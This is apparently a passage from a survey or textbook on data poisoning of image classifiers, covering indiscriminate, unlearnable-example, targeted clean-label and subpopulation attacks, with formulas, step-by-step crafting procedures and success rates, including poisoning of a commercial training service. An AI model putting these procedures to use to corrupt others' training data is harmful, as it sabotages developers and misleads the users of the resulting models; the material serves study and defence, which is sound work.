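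Here $L$ is the loss on validation data. This is the earlier formula combined with the chain rule, but TGDA evaluates it at the victim's current weights rather than at a minimum. The standard conjugate gradient method computes the product without building or inverting $H$. Anticipating the victim's training was essential. When Lu and colleagues kept the victim's weights fixed during the attack, the poison lowered a three-layer network's accuracy by only 0.02 points.

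TGDA also uses a second neural network, a generator that turns ordinary training images and their labels into poison. The attack updates the generator's weights instead of adjusting poisoned images one at a time. Lu and colleagues first trained the generator to reproduce its input, so the poison it made against neural networks still looked like normal images with correct labels. The generator produces the whole poisoned set in one pass, and adding more poisoned images doesn't make the attack slower.

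With the 3% budget, TGDA lowered the accuracy of the convolutional network on MNIST from 99.1% to 98.0%, and that of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, from 95.0% to 89.4% on CIFAR-10. Both networks made more than twice as many errors after poisoning. Logistic regression on MNIST lost 2.8 points, more than the convolutional network, but its errors rose by only about a third. By Suya and colleagues' standard, an attack with 3% poison succeeds only if it lowers accuracy by more than 3 points, so TGDA succeeded on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST.

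Label flipping had almost no effect on the networks. The two MNIST networks lost no more than 0.1 points, even when there were as many flipped examples as clean training examples.

### How much poison it takes to reach a bad model

Editing a network's weights directly would do far more damage than poisoning its training data. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) compared the two on the MNIST convolutional network. The TGDA poisoning attack had moved the weights by 74% of their original size and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, while a direct attack that moved them by only 50% lowered it by 24.8 points. So there are very bad models close to the good one, and Lu and colleagues asked how much poison it would take to make training end at one of them.

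Let $w$ be the weights the attacker wants, $g_c$ the average gradient of the loss on the clean data at those weights, and $g_p$ the average gradient on the poison. Training can settle at $w$ only if the two pulls cancel:

$$g_c + \epsilon\, g_p = 0$$

where $\epsilon$ is the budget as a share of the clean training set. Lu and colleagues call $w$ poisoning reachable if some set of poisoned points satisfies this condition.

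In logistic regression, a bad model is confidently wrong about much of the clean data, so the clean data pulls its weights towards zero, and the poisoned data has to counteract that pull. A poisoned point that the bad model classifies correctly with score $t$ pulls with strength $t/(1+e^t)$, which is never more than about 0.278. If $t$ is small, the pull is weak, and if $t$ is large, the model already fits the point so well that almost no gradient remains. Placing the point further away can't overcome this limit, so the attacker needs more points. Least-squares regression has no such limit, and if the inputs are unbounded, an attacker can reach any weights with any nonzero amount of poisoned data.

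For a classifier with $c$ classes trained with cross-entropy, the budget must satisfy

$$\epsilon \;\ge\; \tau = \max\left\{\frac{\langle w, g_c\rangle}{\mathcal{W}\left(\frac{c-1}{e}\right)},\; 0\right\}$$

where $\langle w, g_c\rangle$ is the inner product of the weights and the clean gradient, and $\mathcal{W}(z)$ is the number $u$ for which $u e^u = z$. The denominator is 0.278 for two classes and about 1.10 for ten. In a deep network, $w$ stands for the weights of the last layer. A budget below $\tau$ can't reach the chosen weights, but a budget above it guarantees success only for two-class linear models with unrestricted poison.

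Lu and colleagues give a toy example with three inputs, at −1, 0 and +1, where the outer two are positive and the middle one is negative. Logistic regression gives every input a two-thirds probability of being positive. Suppose the attacker wants to raise that probability to four fifths. The inner product is then 0.185, so $\tau$ is $0.185/0.278$, or about 0.66, which means two poisoned points for the three clean ones. Counting gives the same answer, since adding two positives makes four of the five points positive.

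Both models in this example label every input positive, so the attacker would have added two poisoned points without causing any extra errors. The bound applies to particular weights and doesn't directly limit the loss of accuracy. For logistic regression on MNIST, halving the target weights left the target's accuracy unchanged but lowered $\tau$ from 1.15 to 0.54, and the damage from a 3% budget rose from 23.0 to 44.1 percentage points. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later used the bound in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* to estimate how hard it is to change the prediction on a single image.

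Lu and colleagues also use the reachability condition in an attack they call gradient cancelling. The attacker finds a bad model by editing the weights directly, then adjusts the poisoned images until their gradient at that model cancels the gradient of the clean data. Because the target weights stay fixed, the attacker doesn't have to simulate training. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, after the victim trained from scratch. Budgets are shares of the clean training set, and the second column gives the accuracy loss the attacker aimed for.

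| Model and data | Target | TGDA, 3% | Cancelling, 3% | Cancelling, 10% | Cancelling, 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.9 | 2.8 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 20.0 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 24.8 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.7 | 5.5 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.8 | 4.4 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 |

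Logistic regression lost far more accuracy than the networks, partly because Lu and colleagues chose a much worse target model for it. With 3% poison, the attack did about a third of the intended damage to logistic regression, slightly less to the three-layer network, and nearly two thirds to ResNet-18. With 10%, it did 90% of the intended damage to logistic regression and between 49% and 81% to the networks. The data also matter, since Suya and colleagues found that linear SVMs lost between 2 and 33 points with 3% poison, a range that includes the 14 points ResNet-18 lost with the same budget.

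Some of this damage on MNIST came from giving pixels values outside the range of the real data. When Lu and colleagues clipped the values to that range, the loss from 3% poison fell to 11.3 points for logistic regression, 3.3 for the three-layer network and 5.9 for the convolutional one. The attacker also knew the victim's architecture and clean training data. The largest training set had 100,000 images, and every model started from random weights, so these figures are a poor guide to pretrained or much larger models.

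### Unlearnable examples

Sometimes the owners of the data poison it themselves. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) mentions a company that gathered more than three billion face images without consent. People who object to this can add faint noise to their photos before posting them, so that a model trained on those photos fails on unaltered ones. Researchers call such photos unlearnable examples.

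Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, assumed that the owner can alter their own images once, before release, but can't see the rest of the training set or interfere with training. Their noise changes each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels. Ordinary poison aims to raise the victim's loss on clean data, but this noise is meant to lower the loss on the training images:

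$$\min_\theta\,\min_{\delta}\; \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)$$

The procedure alternates between training a surrogate model for a few steps and adjusting the noise $\delta$, until the model makes almost no errors. The idea is that a model with no errors to correct learns nothing more from the image. With noise on every CIFAR-10 training image, ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images fell from about 95% to 20%, where guessing would give 10%.

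Yu and colleagues found a more specific explanation. They took the noise from five methods and trained a linear classifier to predict each image's label from its noise alone. It got 100% of the training labels right for four methods and 91.5% for the fifth, compared with 49.9% when they trained it on the clean images. The noise is therefore a shortcut that lets the network predict the label without learning what the objects look like. Test images don't contain this noise, so the network fails on them.

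Two of the five methods made noise that raises a trained model's loss or pushes the model towards a wrong label. This noise also worked, so a low loss can't be the whole explanation. Yu and colleagues also generated random noise that formed a separate cluster for each class, without optimising it against any model. It was as harmful as the optimised noise, and making enough for ImageNet, a large photo collection, took seconds instead of dozens of hours.

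A shortcut stops working if enough training images lack it. Huang and colleagues added noise to different shares of the CIFAR-10 training set and compared training on the whole set with training on only the clean images. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 in per cent.

| Share of images with noise | Trained on all images | Trained on clean images only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 95.0 | 95.0 |
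| 40% | 93.1 | 92.6 |
| 80% | 86.9 | 84.3 |
| 100% | 19.9 | – |

Even with noise on 80% of the images, the model did slightly better than one trained on only the clean 20%. An attacker who can only add poison cannot remove the clean data, so even a budget of 100% of the clean training set leaves half of the combined set clean. Lu and colleagues (2022) tried this kind of noise as ordinary poison with a 3% budget, and ResNet-18 lost only 0.2 points of accuracy. A simplified version of TGDA that altered every training image reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 16.7%.

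Owners can still protect themselves if they control all the images of one class. Huang and colleagues added noise to every training photo of 50 people in a face dataset that also included 10,525 others. The model recognised the 50 people in 16% of clean test photos and the others in 86%. The result resembles that of a subpopulation attack, but it required access to all of the group's training data.

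The protection from unlearnable examples may not last. Huang and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to increase its loss, brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 back up to 79%. A developer can also keep copied photos until a better training method comes along, because the owners can't change those copies. Lu and colleagues cite the criticism that unlearnable examples give "a false sense of security". Researchers have continued to develop them, and *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) lists versions for music, text and medical data.

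## Targeted poisoning of neural networks

The strongest attack that Lu and colleagues tested reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 14 percentage points, using poison equal to 3% of the clean training set. An attacker who wants only one wrong answer can get it with far less poison and leave the model's other answers almost unchanged.

The attacker chooses a target input $x_t$, which is not in the training set, and a wrong label $y_{adv}$, then looks for the poison that makes the trained model most confident in that label:

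$$\min_{D_p \in \Phi}\; \ell(x_t, y_{adv};\, \theta^\star) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^\star \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \ell(D \cup D_p,\, \theta)$$

A targeted attacker needs the exact target input in advance, while an indiscriminate attacker can compute the outer loss on any typical data. Most experiments also count an attack as successful only if the model gives the target the label $y_{adv}$, rather than some other wrong label.

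A targeted attack also has to leave overall accuracy intact, or the developer may notice it before deployment. The formula doesn't enforce this, so attackers mostly rely on a small poisoning budget, and researchers check the accuracy after training. *MetaPoison*, by Huang and colleagues, reports a negligible effect on accuracy except when 10% of the training set was poisoned.

### Poison with correct labels

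The simplest targeted attack is to add the target to the training set with the wrong label. A network flexible enough to memorise its training data will then give the target that label at test time. But the attacker has to control the labels, and a person checking the data could spot the mistake.

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) avoided both problems with clean-label poison, meaning images that even an expert would label as the attacker wants. An attacker could put such images online, wait for a program to collect them, and let the victim's staff label them. In one example, a retailer wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer can't edit that email, which rules out an evasion attack, but it can send its own email to people at the organisation that trains the filter.

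In experiments, "clean-label" usually means that each poisoned image starts as a real photo of the labelled class and that no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount, often 8 of 255 brightness levels, so the label stays correct.

### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, had already flipped single predictions by making invisible changes to training images. An influence function, a tool that statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s, estimates how a fitted model would change if one data point counted slightly more. If a training example $z$ gets a little extra weight, the loss on a test example $z_{test}$ changes at the rate

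$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{test}) = -\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z_{test})^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\,\ell(z)$$

The last factor is the pull of $z$ on the parameters, which is strong if the model fits $z$ badly. The matrix $H^{-1}$, the inverse of the second derivatives of the training loss, converts this pull into a movement of the parameters. The movement is small in directions where it would sharply increase the loss on the other training examples. The first factor measures how much the movement affects the loss on the test example. Deleting $z$ from a set of $n$ examples is equivalent to giving it an extra weight of $-1/n$, so it should change the test loss by about $-\mathcal{I}/n$. For logistic regression on MNIST, these estimates closely matched the changes in test loss when Koh and Liang deleted examples and retrained the model.

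An attacker needs to know instead which way to move the pixels of $z$. Replacing the last factor by its derivative with respect to the pixels gives the answer:

$$-\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z_{test})^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_x\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z)$$

This is mathematically the same attack that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used on the SVM, and the theory again assumes a convex loss. To meet that condition, Koh and Liang took Inception v3, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, and froze every layer but the last, which reduced training to logistic regression on fixed features. They retrained the last layer to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each.

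The clean model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Koh and Liang attacked each of the 591 separately, starting from the unaltered training set each time. Altering one of the 1,800 training images per attack flipped 335 predictions, or 57%. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one.

The changes were so small that rounding each pixel to one of 256 levels erases them. Ordinary image files store only those 256 levels, so an attacker who uploads such files couldn't deliver the changes. The altered images moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but by about that whole distance when measured in the features that feed the last layer.

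Attacks worked much better on some training images than on others. The image the model was least sure about contained both a dog and a fish, and an invisible change to it flipped the model's predictions on 16 of 30 photos of Koh's dog in various poses. That comes close to poisoning a subpopulation, except that Koh and Liang used all 30 photos to craft the change. They expected attacks to get harder as the training set grows.

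### Feature collisions

Shafahi and colleagues found a more direct way to attack the same kind of model. Let $f(x)$ be the features that the frozen network computes for an image $x$. To make the model call a fish a dog, the attacker takes the fish as the target $t$ and any photo of a dog as the base $b$, and computes the poison

$$p = \arg\min_x\; \lVert f(x)-f(t)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x-b\rVert^2$$

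The first term is small when the network's features for the poison nearly match those for the fish, and the second when the poison still looks like the original dog to a person. A larger $\beta$ makes the image look more natural but the features match less closely. Both terms can be small at once because certain tiny changes to the pixels sharply change a deep network's features. Shafahi and colleagues call the result a feature collision.

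The optimisation starts from the base image and alternates between two steps. The forward step moves the image a short way towards the target in feature space:

$$\hat{x} = x - \lambda\,\nabla_x \lVert f(x)-f(t)\rVert^2$$

The backward step pulls it part of the way back to the base image:

$$x = \frac{\hat{x} + \lambda\beta\, b}{1+\lambda\beta}$$

With $\lambda\beta = 0.25$, for example, the new image is 80% $\hat{x}$ and 20% base. The attacker repeats this up to about a thousand times and then adds the finished image to the training set, where a human checker would label it "dog".

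A clean model would classify this image as a fish because it has the features of one, but its label is "dog". Training therefore rotates the decision boundary in feature space until the poison lies on the dog side, and the target, which is close to the poison, ends up there too. If the last layer has weights $w$, the scores of poison and target differ by at most $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert f(p)-f(t)\rVert$, so a model that classifies the poison as a dog by more than this margin must also classify the target as a dog. The training set doesn't contain the target, so nothing in it moves the target back to the fish side.

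Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on the task that Koh and Liang had used, with the same network. They ran it once for each of the 1,099 test images, adding a single poisoned image each time. It succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 57% for influence functions, and the retrained model's median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%. Accuracy on the other test images, originally 99.5%, fell by 0.2% on average and 0.4% at worst. The attacker needed the network's weights, which anyone could download, but not the victim's training data.

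The comparison makes feature collisions look somewhat better than they are. Shafahi and colleagues also got 100% success when they limited the change in each pixel to 2 brightness levels, but Koh and Liang had allowed less than one level. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the task was unusually easy to poison. The last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 training examples, so it could classify every example correctly, however odd, as long as no two were identical. They warn that 100% success is not generally possible in transfer learning. A version with a third class, cats, also gave 100% success on 100 targets, but it had even more weights for each training example.

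### When every layer trains

The attack depends on the poison and the target keeping the same features, but these may diverge once the developer also trains the earlier layers. To study this, Shafahi and colleagues took a small convolutional network already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained all its layers for ten more passes through the data, after adding a poisoned frog image meant to make the model misclassify an aeroplane.

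The attack failed with a single poisoned image. Before retraining, the image's features overlapped with the target's, but afterwards they were grouped with those of other frogs, while the target's remained with those of the aeroplanes. The final boundary hardly moved, whereas in the dog-and-fish test the poison had turned it by an average of 23 degrees. Feature collisions exploit small flaws in the early layers, and training on a correctly labelled poison corrects those flaws.

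To get around this, Shafahi and colleagues used many poisoned images, each made from a different base, and blended a faint copy of the target into every one. At 30% opacity, the blend is $0.3\,t + 0.7\,b$, which is the starting point for the collision procedure. The network then has to find features that separate the target from dozens of different images that contain traces of it. In the successful attacks, the final boundary again stayed where it was, but the retrained early layers moved the target's features in among those of the base class.

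About 50 poisoned images, or 0.1% of the training set, made the network classify a bird as a dog in around 60% of 30 trials. With aeroplanes as targets and frogs as bases, the attack succeeded for 53% of random targets and for 70% of the 50 aeroplanes that the clean model had classified correctly with the least confidence. The network was weak, with 74.5% accuracy on clean data, and training started from trained weights instead of random ones. The overlay also makes it less clear that the poisoned images count as clean-label. Shafahi and colleagues admit that their poisoned frogs don't always look clean, though a checker who has never seen the target may not recognise what is wrong.

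### Surrounding the target

Feature collisions also require the attacker to know the victim's network. Matching hundreds or thousands of features in one network doesn't guarantee a match in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) shows that trying to match them in several networks at once can leave visible traces. In one case, an attack meant to make a network classify a fish as a hook left parts of the fish visible in the photos of hooks.

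Their alternative, the convex polytope attack, surrounds the target instead of copying it. It looks for poisoned images $p_1,\dots,p_k$ whose features have the target's features as a weighted average:

$$f(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\, f(p_j), \qquad c_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j = 1$$

For a linear last layer, the target's score is then the same weighted average of the poisoned images' scores. If training puts all of them on one side of the boundary, the target must be there too. No single image has to come close to the target, and the weights $c_j$ can differ between surrogate networks, so the attacker has more ways to satisfy the condition on all the networks.

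Zhu and colleagues tried to make networks classify 50 frogs as ships. The victim networks retrained only their last layer, on 500 images that included five poisoned ships. Feature collisions succeeded at most half of the time against each of the eight types of victim network, while the polytope attack succeeded about half of the time or more against most of them. The attacker had 18 surrogate networks and could change pixels by about 25 levels, three times the usual limit. Against victims that trained every layer, the polytope attack almost always failed until Zhu and colleagues applied the polytope condition to several layers at once. It then succeeded more than 60% of the time, but only against architectures that were also among the surrogates.

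### MetaPoison

All these attacks rely on a trained network whose features the attacker can study in advance. A victim who starts from random weights has no such network. To attack these victims, *MetaPoison* returns to the bilevel problem. Muñoz-González and colleagues had differentiated through 60 to 200 training steps of one model. Huang and colleagues looked only two steps ahead, but from many different points in training:

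1. Prepare 24 surrogate networks, each at a different stage of training.
2. Give each one two training steps on data that includes the poison, then measure its loss on the target with the wrong label.
3. Average this loss over the 24 networks and change the poisoned images to lower it.
4. Train every surrogate a little further, and restart any that has finished from new random weights.
5. Repeat the cycle 60 times.

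Poison crafted on only one surrogate would fit that network's weights at that moment and fail on others. Using a set of surrogates at staggered stages of training forces the poison to steer training toward the attacker's goal both early and late, and from different starting points.

In *MetaPoison*, Huang and colleagues poisoned 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and trained each victim network from scratch. For each pair of classes, they made a separate set of poisoned images for each of ten targets and trained six victims on each set. The attack succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the network and the classes, while feature collisions had a 0% success rate at every budget. *MetaPoison* also did better on the fine-tuning task from *Poison Frogs*, reaching 100% with about 25 poisoned images and no overlay. Its poisoned images didn't collide with the target in feature space,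 so they must have worked in some other way.

Huang and colleagues also used this method to alter training images of birds so that the model would fail to recognise one particular bird, as a person might alter photos of themselves to avoid being identified later. The attack succeeded in every run, and a similar attack on aeroplanes succeeded 95% of the time, with any wrong label counted as success. The attacks needed a budget of 10% of the training data, which on CIFAR-10 covers every training image of the class.

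They also uploaded poisoned data to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains an image classifier without revealing its architecture. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded.

### Gradient matching

*MetaPoison* took about six hours on one graphics processor to make 500 poisoned images for CIFAR-10. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimated that the same method would need more than 500 days for ImageNet, and replaced it with one that took less than four hours. They started from an attack that clean-label poisoning forbids, which is to add the target to the training data with the wrong label. That would work because every training step would lower the loss on the wrong label. Clean-label poison can have a similar effect if it produces a similar gradient.

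Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss on the target with the wrong label, and let $g_p$ be the sum of the gradients on the poisoned images with their correct labels:

$$g_t = \nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_t, y_{adv};\theta), \qquad g_p = \sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_i+\Delta_i,\, y_i;\theta)$$

The attack adjusts the pixel changes $\Delta_i$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{B} = 1 - \frac{\langle g_t, g_p\rangle}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert}$$

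The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposed. A small training step of size $\eta$ along $-g_p$ changes the target's loss on the wrong label by about $-\eta\langle g_t, g_p\rangle$. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, training on the poison therefore also trains the victim's model to give the target the wrong label. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction because the size of the gradients varies too much during training.

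The attacker needs only one trained network, whose weights stay fixed, and doesn't have to process the clean data. The poisoned images all come from the class $y_{adv}$. They start with random changes within the pixel limit, and after each update the attack cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. Geiping and colleagues ran 250 updates from each of eight random starts and kept the version with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

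They proved that the attack drives the model towards a stationary point of the loss on the wrong label if the victim's gradient on the clean and poisoned data together stays within 90 degrees of $g_t$ and the steps are small enough. The attack can't guarantee the angle condition, since it aligns the gradients at only one set of weights. In a poisoned ResNet-18, however, the average cosine stayed positive throughout training, while in a clean one it turned negative after the first phase.

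Victims usually crop and flip their training images at random, which can disrupt the attacker's pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, poison made without allowing for this succeeded 100% of the time if the victim used the images unchanged, but only 32.5% of the time if the victim cropped and flipped them. When the attacker applied the same random changes while making the poison, success rose to 91%.

Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of runs on ResNet-18 with random starting weights, when 1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned and each pixel could change by at most 16 brightness levels. *MetaPoison* succeeded in 42.5% of runs. Feature collisions succeeded in only 1.25%, even though the crafting procedure was otherwise the same. Each figure averages ten random targets, with eight victim models retrained for each target.

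Geiping and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of ImageNet's training images, changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels, and trained ResNet-18 from random weights. They trained one victim model for each of ten targets, and the attack succeeded on eight. The poisoned images amounted to around half of one class, because they all came from the same class and each of ImageNet's 1,000 roughly equal classes makes up about 0.1% of the data.

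Geiping and colleagues also attacked Google's service, with one target, 0.1% of the training data poisoned and a looser limit of 32 levels on the change to each pixel. The wrong label was the model's top prediction in one of five runs and among its top five in all of them.

### The same attacks under other conditions

By 2020, published success rates for targeted attacks had reached 100%, but each team had chosen its own networks, classes, pixel limits and training methods. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) first rebuilt the original tests and then changed one condition at a time, with about 100 trials for each. The table gives success rates in per cent.

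| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As in the original tests | 92 | 88 |
| Pixel changes limited to 8 levels | 7 | 80 |
| Victim uses ResNet-18 | 4 | 88 |
| Last layer trained on CIFAR-10, the rest on CIFAR-100 | 16 | 100 |
| Attacker doesn't know the architecture | 4 | 16 |
| Target image flipped left to right | 7 | 40 |

The polytope attack had used ResNet-18 from the start, so the third row is not a new test for it. The fourth row is closer to real transfer learning, since earlier experiments had pretrained and fine-tuned the networks on overlapping data. Normalising the images and adding random crops and flips cut the success rate of feature collisions to 42%. When training also used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the most common training algorithm, the rate was 51%.

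The last row tests how exactly an attacker must know the target. If mirroring a photo defeats most attacks, an attacker who wants a camera to misclassify a car or a face can't count on poison made from one photo of it. Schwarzschild and colleagues used the flip as a rough stand-in for photographing the same object again, which they couldn't do with CIFAR-10. They did not repeat this test on gradient matching, which already allows for flips of the poisoned images but not of the target.

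Some poison that earlier papers had called clean was also plainly visible. One cat had become unrecognisable, and an aeroplane was covered in noise.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then set up a standard test with randomly chosen classes and targets, image changes limited to 8 brightness levels, and ordinary training methods. In the transfer-learning version, the victim trains only the last layer, and 1% of its CIFAR-10 data is poisoned. When the victim trains from scratch, the attacker poisons 500 images in CIFAR-10 or 250 of the 100,000 in TinyImageNet. The table gives success rates in per cent and includes bullseye polytope, a later variant of the polytope attack.

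| Attack | CIFAR-10, last layer, known network | CIFAR-10, last layer, unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 44 |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26 | 32 |

Gradient matching was the only attack that had much success against CIFAR-10 victims trained from scratch. Its 26% success rate is an average over three architectures. The attacker crafted the poison on ResNet-18, where it succeeded 45% of the time, but it succeeded only 8% of the time on VGG11, which has a quite different design. Geiping and colleagues later used six surrogates covering all three architectures, which raised the rate on VGG11 to 35% and the average to about 41%. The low rate on VGG11 therefore came largely from the choice of surrogate, and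 an attacker with more computing power can improve it.

The benchmark also shows that two attacks with the same percentage budget are not comparable unless their training sets are the same size. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poison at 1% while they increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The success rate of feature collisions rose from 46% to 78%, while that of the polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%.

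To gauge how much data a real attacker might control, they searched Google Images for the name of each CIFAR-10 class. The largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. An attacker who ran one such site could poison perhaps a tenth of a class, or 0.01% of a dataset like ImageNet.

### Easy and hard targets

Success also varies widely between individual attacks, which averages over random targets hide. Xu and colleagues took the first 100 test images of aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 and used gradient matching to push each image towards each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with 1% of the training set poisoned. They trained eight victim models from scratch for each of these 900 attacks. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded against all eight victims and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

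To predict which targets would resist, Xu and colleagues looked at how a model learns them without any poison. They trained $M$ clean networks from different random weights for $N$ passes through the data, and recorded how often the networks classified the image correctly along the way:

$$\text{EPA} = \frac{\#\{(m,n) : \hat{y}_{m,n} = y_t\}}{MN}$$

Here $\hat{y}_{m,n}$ is the label that network $m$ gives the image after pass $n$, and $\#$ counts the cases in which it matches the true label $y_t$. They call this share ergodic prediction accuracy. For CIFAR-10 they used 100 networks and 40 passes, so an image that was classified correctly 3,600 times out of 4,000 has a score of 0.9. An image that the networks classify correctly from early in training onward scores close to 1 and should be hard to poison. An image whose predicted label keeps changing probably lies near a decision boundary,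 where a small push is enough to change the prediction.

In each class, Xu and colleagues then attacked the 50 images with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. Among aeroplanes, gradient matching succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-scoring images and 93.83% on the low-scoring ones. Attacks on a car image with a score of 0.9988 succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 99% for one with a score of 0.0275.

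Networks trained on clean data nearly always misclassified that second car, though, so the attacker had little left to do. Before a later analysis, Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of 9,000 pairs of image and wrong class because a clean model already gave the label the attacker wanted. Such cases make the gap between easy and hard targets look larger than the poison alone would make it.

In another test, Xu and colleagues picked images that the finished model classified correctly with more than 98% confidence, but whose scores averaged 0.92. The attack succeeded on 90.5% of these, compared with 46.8% of images whose scores averaged 0.996. The finished model was almost equally confident about both groups, so the difference could not have been predicted from its confidence alone.

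Raising the poisoning budget from 1% to 5% of the training set increased the success rate only from 64% to 73% for ten CIFAR-10 images with the highest scores. Images with low scores were still easy targets at a budget of 0.1%, where attacks succeeded 70% of the time. Success also depended on the choice of wrong label. For ships, the average success rate was 67% with the hardest wrong class and 93% with the easiest. To predict such differences, Xu and colleagues measured how large a single gradient step on the clean model's weights would have to be to produce the wrong label, and combined this with the reachability bound of Lu and colleagues.

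Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge attacks on the hardest targets, because security concerns the worst case and an average includes targets that almost any attack could flip. This is a good test of an attack that is supposed to work on any input. An attacker who must get one particular face or file past a classifier can't swap it for an easier one, so a 79% average is a poor guide to that attacker's chances. For a developer, however, the worst case is the easiest target, since an attacker with several acceptable targets will choose the weakest. Xu and colleagues advise defenders to use the same scores and give extra protection to the images with the lowest ones.

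The predictor works better for images with very high or low scores than for those in between. Among 200 random aeroplane images, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, compared with −0.51 for bullseye polytope. It failed on TinyImageNet, where the expected order was reversed for one wrong class: gradient matching succeeded on 66% of runs with the highest-scoring images and 25% with the lowest-scoring ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that 500 training images per class were too few for the networks to learn stable predictions.

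## Subpopulation poisoning: definition, procedure and results

A targeted attacker needs the exact input in advance, and Schwarzschild and colleagues found that mirroring the target image was enough to defeat most of the attacks they tested. A targeted attack is therefore no use to someone who wants a mail filter to junk all of one company's newsletters, because it would have to work on newsletters that haven't been written yet.

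Jagielski and colleagues first described subpopulation attacks in a short workshop paper in 2019. They tested the attacks on one dataset, UCI Adult, where a model uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In their most striking result, 78 poisoned records cut the model's accuracy on one group from 100% to 7.7%. The group had 47 members in a training set of 7,841 people, and the poisoned records equaled just under 1% of that set. The full paper, which Jagielski wrote with Severi, Pousette Harger and Oprea, appeared at the security conference CCS in 2021. It added experiments on photos, faces and film reviews, and on much larger networks.

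### The filter function

The filter function $\mathcal{F}$ returns 1 for inputs in the attacker's chosen group and 0 for all others. Target damage is measured on inputs with $\mathcal{F}(x)=1$ and collateral damage on inputs with $\mathcal{F}(x)=0$.

If $\mathcal{F}$ returns 1 for every input, target damage is the rise in error over the whole distribution, which an indiscriminate attacker tries to maximise, and no inputs remain on which to measure collateral damage. If $\mathcal{F}$ returns 1 for a single input $x_t$, target damage depends on one prediction and collateral damage covers every other input, as in a targeted attack. This second case differs slightly from most targeted attacks because the definition counts any wrong label as damage, while most targeted attackers want a particular one. Jagielski and colleagues note that the definition is easy to change to require a particular label.

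If the group makes up a share $p$ of all inputs, the model's overall error rises by

$$p \cdot \text{Target} + (1-p)\cdot \text{Collateral}$$

If a group makes up 1% of inputs, misclassifying every member adds at most one percentage point to the overall error rate, about as much as a one-point drop in accuracy on all other inputs (collateral damage).

An attacker can use any filter function to define a target group, but the victim's model may be unable to misclassify only that group. In 2019 Jagielski and colleagues illustrated this with a linear classifier. The boundary can tilt to cut off a group at the edge of its class, but any straight line that puts a group in the middle on the wrong side also misclassifies a large part of the class. They therefore consider the choice of group as important to the attacker as the choice of poison.

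### Are 30 photos of a dog a subpopulation?

Koh and Liang altered one training image and flipped a model's predictions on 16 of 30 photos of the same dog. They designed the poison to raise the average loss on all 30 photos, which makes this a targeted attack with 30 targets. The photos formally count as a subpopulation, because a filter function could return 1 for those 30 files and 0 for everything else, but the attacker has already seen every member.

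The rule "any photo of this dog" is different because it also covers photos not yet taken. The dog's photos are then a subpopulation, and the 30 files are a sample from it. The result of 16 out of 30 is a poor estimate of target damage under this rule because the poison was crafted and tested on the same photos. Accuracy on the training set is a poor estimate of a model's accuracy for the same reason. For a better estimate, Koh and Liang would have had to craft the poison on some of the photos and test it on the rest. The photos showed the dog in many poses and settings, so the effect might well have carried over to new ones, but they didn't test this.

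A single poisoned image can belong to either a targeted or a subpopulation attack, depending on which inputs the attacker wants to affect. In practice, the two differ in whether the damage generalises to unseen members of the subpopulation.

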